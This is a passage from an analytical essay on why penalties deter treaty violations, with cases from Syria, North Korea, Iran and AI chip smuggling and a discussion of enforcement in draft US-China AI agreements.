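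If the cheating state has an ally that can veto any penalty and would do so nine times out of ten, the chance of joint action falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The penalty then has to be 100 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

| Chance of joint action | Penalty needed if detection is 50% likely | Penalty needed if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times the gain | Equal to the gain |
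| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 10 times | 5 times |
| 2% (a veto is likely) | 100 times | 50 times |

Perfect inspection would halve the penalty needed to deter a violation in every row, but the likely veto multiplies it by ten. A treaty with excellent verification can therefore still fail to deter a state that has a powerful ally.

The likelihood of punishment also depends on how many countries have to agree. If three countries are each willing to act 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a penalty that needs all three will be imposed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If any one of them can impose it alone, it will be imposed in 49 per cent. Allowing countries to act alone therefore makes punishment more likely, but it also lets a single government decide who is guilty.

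### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, helped arrange the deal, and the American threat worked quickly. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country the following June.

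But the Syrian government kept using chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW, the body that runs the treaty, blamed the government that October. Russia then vetoed attempts to renew the team's mandate, which ended its investigations and made a penalty less likely.

No country has a veto in the OPCW, so Russia could not stop the other members from acting. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In April 2021, after these investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member. The members had acted together, but losing these rights was a minor penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

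The heavier penalties came from a few countries acting on their own. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after a chlorine attack in Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer afterwards, although by then the government was winning the war and had less need to use chemical weapons.

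Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into places that had stayed closed to them during more than a decade of Syria's treaty membership. In 2025 the OPCW wanted to examine more than 100 sites with possible links to chemical weapons.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favour, and tightened them several times up to 2017. By then North Korea had carried out six tests. The great powers had voted together for a decade without stopping the programme. North Korea's leaders probably regarded the bomb as protection against invasion or overthrow, which no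 loss of trade could outweigh.

Joint action then broke down. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia began buying North Korean shells and missiles, which gave it a reason to protect North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN expert panel that had tracked sanctions evasion since 2009, although 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to keep it and China abstained. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. Russia cannot veto the new team, but the team has no UN mandate, and Russia and China can dismiss its reports as the work of the United States and its allies.

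The sanctions themselves remain in force, because the United States could veto any vote to lift them. A veto preserves whatever is already in place, and the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this to make sanctions easier to restore. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but if a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

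Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint about Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions void and said they would not apply them. A rule that avoids the veto can make a penalty legal, but governments still have to impose it. Much of this penalty depended on China, which was by far the largest buyer of Iran's oil.

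In 2025, Israel and the United States used force against Iran without waiting for the Security Council. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Israel in particular thought that an Iranian bomb would threaten its existence, so it was willing to accept the burden of stopping one without a coalition.

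The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors in July, and at the end of 2025 they still could not verify where its most dangerous material was. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held about 440 kilograms of this material, uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Force can therefore raise the penalty for cheating while making it harder to track any nuclear material that survives.

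Iran's case also shows that the simple condition leaves out the chance that a state is punished even if it complies. The United States restored its own sanctions in 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. In the original example, a cheating state had a 10 per cent chance of suffering the penalty. If a complying state has a 5 per cent chance of suffering it anyway, cheating adds only 5 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 20 times the gain, instead of 10, to deter cheating.

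### Smuggled chips

American controls on AI chips are testing whether one country can enforce a rule in other countries' territory. The United States claims authority over Nvidia's advanced chips wherever they go, but its officials cannot search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur without Malaysia's consent. In 2023 the US Commerce Department had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

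The condition for states applies to smugglers too. If a dealer makes $5 million on a shipment, has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, and then a 30 per cent chance of being prosecuted by the local authorities, the penalty would have to exceed $166 million to deter him or her. Fines and prison terms cannot easily reach that level, so the United States needs other governments to look harder for smugglers and prosecute them more often.

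Some governments have begun to act. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that suppliers had sent on to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring traders to request a permit at least 30 days before they export American AI chips or move them through the country. Smuggling these chips now breaks Malaysian as well as American law, so Malaysian police can act without a request from Washington. The rule works only if customs officers also inspect shipments from traders who have not applied for a permit.

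Malaysia had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wants to be a data centre hub and Washington was considering limits on chip sales there. The Gulf states are in a similar position. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. If either company let its chips go to China, Washington could refuse the next order without asking any other government. That makes the threat credible, as long as the United States wants compliance more than the sale.

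Technology could also make detection easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that would report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur reaches a chip and the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out China. A thief who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could fake its answers, so the method needs tamper-resistant chips.

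Nvidia had less reason than the government to look for smuggling, since it earns money from every chip it sells. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. PBS News reported that Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek. If both are right, chips can reach China in large numbers without the manufacturer breaking the law.

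Congress may respond by passing a law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for stronger export controls and for action against smugglers. He adds that these measures would give America more leverage if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. A president who opposed such a law could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

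### Renting computing power from abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced AI chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule puts pressure on the data centre's owner, who will want more chips in future and risks losing access to them. It could also seriously harm the Chinese customer. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely.

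But the owner has to know who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent chips through a shell company registered elsewhere, and Findley and colleagues found that about one in ten approaches to company-formation firms led to an offer to set up a company without identification. Regulators would do better to look at how customers use the chips, since few legitimate shell companies need thousands of them for months. A weak host government may be unable to check this, and one that profits from the rent may not want to.

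### Penalties in the AI treaty drafts

The draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China has an unusually explicit plan for dealing with cheats. Scher and colleagues set out several stages:

1. A member raises a concern. The accused country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues think AI moves too fast for that.
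2. The Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
3. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, countries must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

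Under the draft, the United States and China can each block an inspection, but any member with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence may take a Protective Action without the Council's approval, and neither country can block it. One government can therefore launch the most violent response alone, while a visit by inspectors, the mildest physical response, requires rivals to agree.

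Scher and colleagues try to limit abuse. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and may penalise an unjustified one. The threat of a penalty would be a weak safeguard against the United States or China, since neither is likely to vote to penalise itself. The credible evidence could also be wrong, as American claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003.

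Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think clear threats deter better than vague ones. They point to precedents such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate would be much harder to believe from a nuclear-armed country whose data centres had been attacked.

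In two 2026 articles for the website Just Security, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly take a more hopeful view of what states want. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

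If Martin and Kelly are right about what each country gains, the lower steps of the ladder matter most. A government that would lose by racing ahead will hold back without the threat of a penalty if it is confident that its rival is holding back too, and audits can provide that confidence. Scher and colleagues also think a race would harm everyone, but their ladder includes upper steps for leaders who do not believe this.

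Other drafts give different actors the power to stop a project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would support an international AI agency with a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, built on existing export controls. A few chip exporters can withhold chips without a vote of all members, but this has little effect on a country that makes its own.

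Finke describes a more ambitious possibility, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any one member could then halt a violator's work by withholding its own key, without needing the others to act. The equipment for this does not exist yet, and a member could also use its key to blackmail a country that had done nothing wrong. Finke therefore assumes that a breach leads to more familiar responses, such as sanctions or a referral to the Security Council.

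### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not yet agreed on any rule that these penalties could enforce. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents publicly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill Bishop recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*.

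In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. A commentator in the Global Times article *Shenzhen showcases vast potential for China-US cooperation in AI* called this a constructive step. Axios reported that the two governments also planned a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could help with enforcement, because a government that detects something alarming could ask for an explanation before retaliating.

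The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

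No written agreement between the United States and China limits how much computation either may use, lets either send inspectors to the other's data centres, or sets a penalty. Without an agreed text, neither country could show that the other had broken a promise, even one that both leaders made sincerely. For example, if an AI system chose targets and an officer had five seconds to approve each one, American and Chinese lawyers could disagree about whether a human had been involved.

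Trager thinks mutual distrust has overshadowed the talks. Verification could help, since governments can promise more if they can check that promises are kept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. Bishop, who doubts that politics will allow much, proposes quarterly meetings in a neutral country and a system for reporting crises. He wants the two sides to focus on dangers that neither can prevent alone.

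### When a great power cheats

The United States and China, the countries best able to break an AI limit, can each veto a Security Council penalty. The Council's role in AI is also uncertain. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the Council discussed AI's existential risks in September 2026, many members said its work should not intrude on that of other UN agencies.

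Economic sanctions are also weaker against a great power, because imposing them costs other countries so much. Finke concludes that material penalties would do little to hold great powers to an AI agreement, and that these countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most to a country that expects to keep trading with others. Finke points out that a country with very advanced AI might no longer gain much from such trade, so concern for its reputation could restrain it less just when the technology became most dangerous.

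A rival can still respond by giving up its own restraint. If China broke a joint limit on training, the United States could resume large training runs the next day without building a coalition. Both superpowers relied on this threat in Cold War arms control. The threat deters cheating only if the victim finds out in time to catch up, and carrying it out leaves both countries in the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

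How much a state would gain by breaking a joint pause depends on which state it is. The post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by josefely, explains the common view that a slowdown by only one country does not work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is less pessimistic about an American slowdown. It puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If the United States slowed down, those companies would have less to copy. They would also have less to copy if China broke a joint pause, and they would be short of chips. The United States would have more chips if it cheated and would not depend on copying a leader, so China has more reason to insist on strong verification.

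IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines "mutual assured AI malfunction", an idea proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They think a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence, and would attack the rival's data centres with computer viruses or missiles. In their view, the threatened country needs no vote because it has enough at stake to act alone, as Israel did against Iran.

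The comparison with Iran is weak in one important way, since Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Before attacking a rival's project, an American or Chinese leader would have to decide that it was more dangerous than a possible nuclear war, probably on the basis of incomplete intelligence. Cyber sabotage carries less risk of escalation, but its effects may last only until engineers repair the damage. The threat of an attack could still make both governments more cautious, especially if they had a way to warn each other first.

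### When a weak state hosts the cheat

Suppose a foreign company runs a forbidden cluster in a country whose police cannot safely reach it. The host government has gained little or nothing from the breach, so threatening it with a larger penalty will not stop the company. Sanctions would mainly hurt people who had no part in the project, and might leave the government even less able to deal with the cluster.

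Outsiders can pressure the company instead. Its home country can prosecute its managers, and suppliers can refuse to sell it replacement chips. The host government can also invite foreign inspectors or police to do what its own cannot.

Somalia's transitional government similarly relied on foreign navies to fight piracy. In June 2008 the Security Council unanimously allowed them to pursue pirates in Somali waters with the government's consent. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013. Armed guards on merchant ships contributed to the decline, but the naval patrols show that a government can keep its legal authority while others supply the means of enforcement.

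The draft AI agreement treats this case more harshly. It allows Protective Actions against private groups as well as states, including in countries that never joined, without the host country's consent. A country could therefore suffer an air strike because its government lacked the power to close a data centre. Negotiators could reduce this danger by requiring members to offer help first and letting host countries agree in advance to emergency inspections.

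The host country's consent would not guarantee that a data centre was closed if the company that owned it came from a great power. No permanent member of the Security Council had a reason to protect Somali pirates, but the United States or China could veto a mandate to act against one of its own companies if that company had friends in government. Other countries might also decide that closing one data centre was not worth the confrontation.
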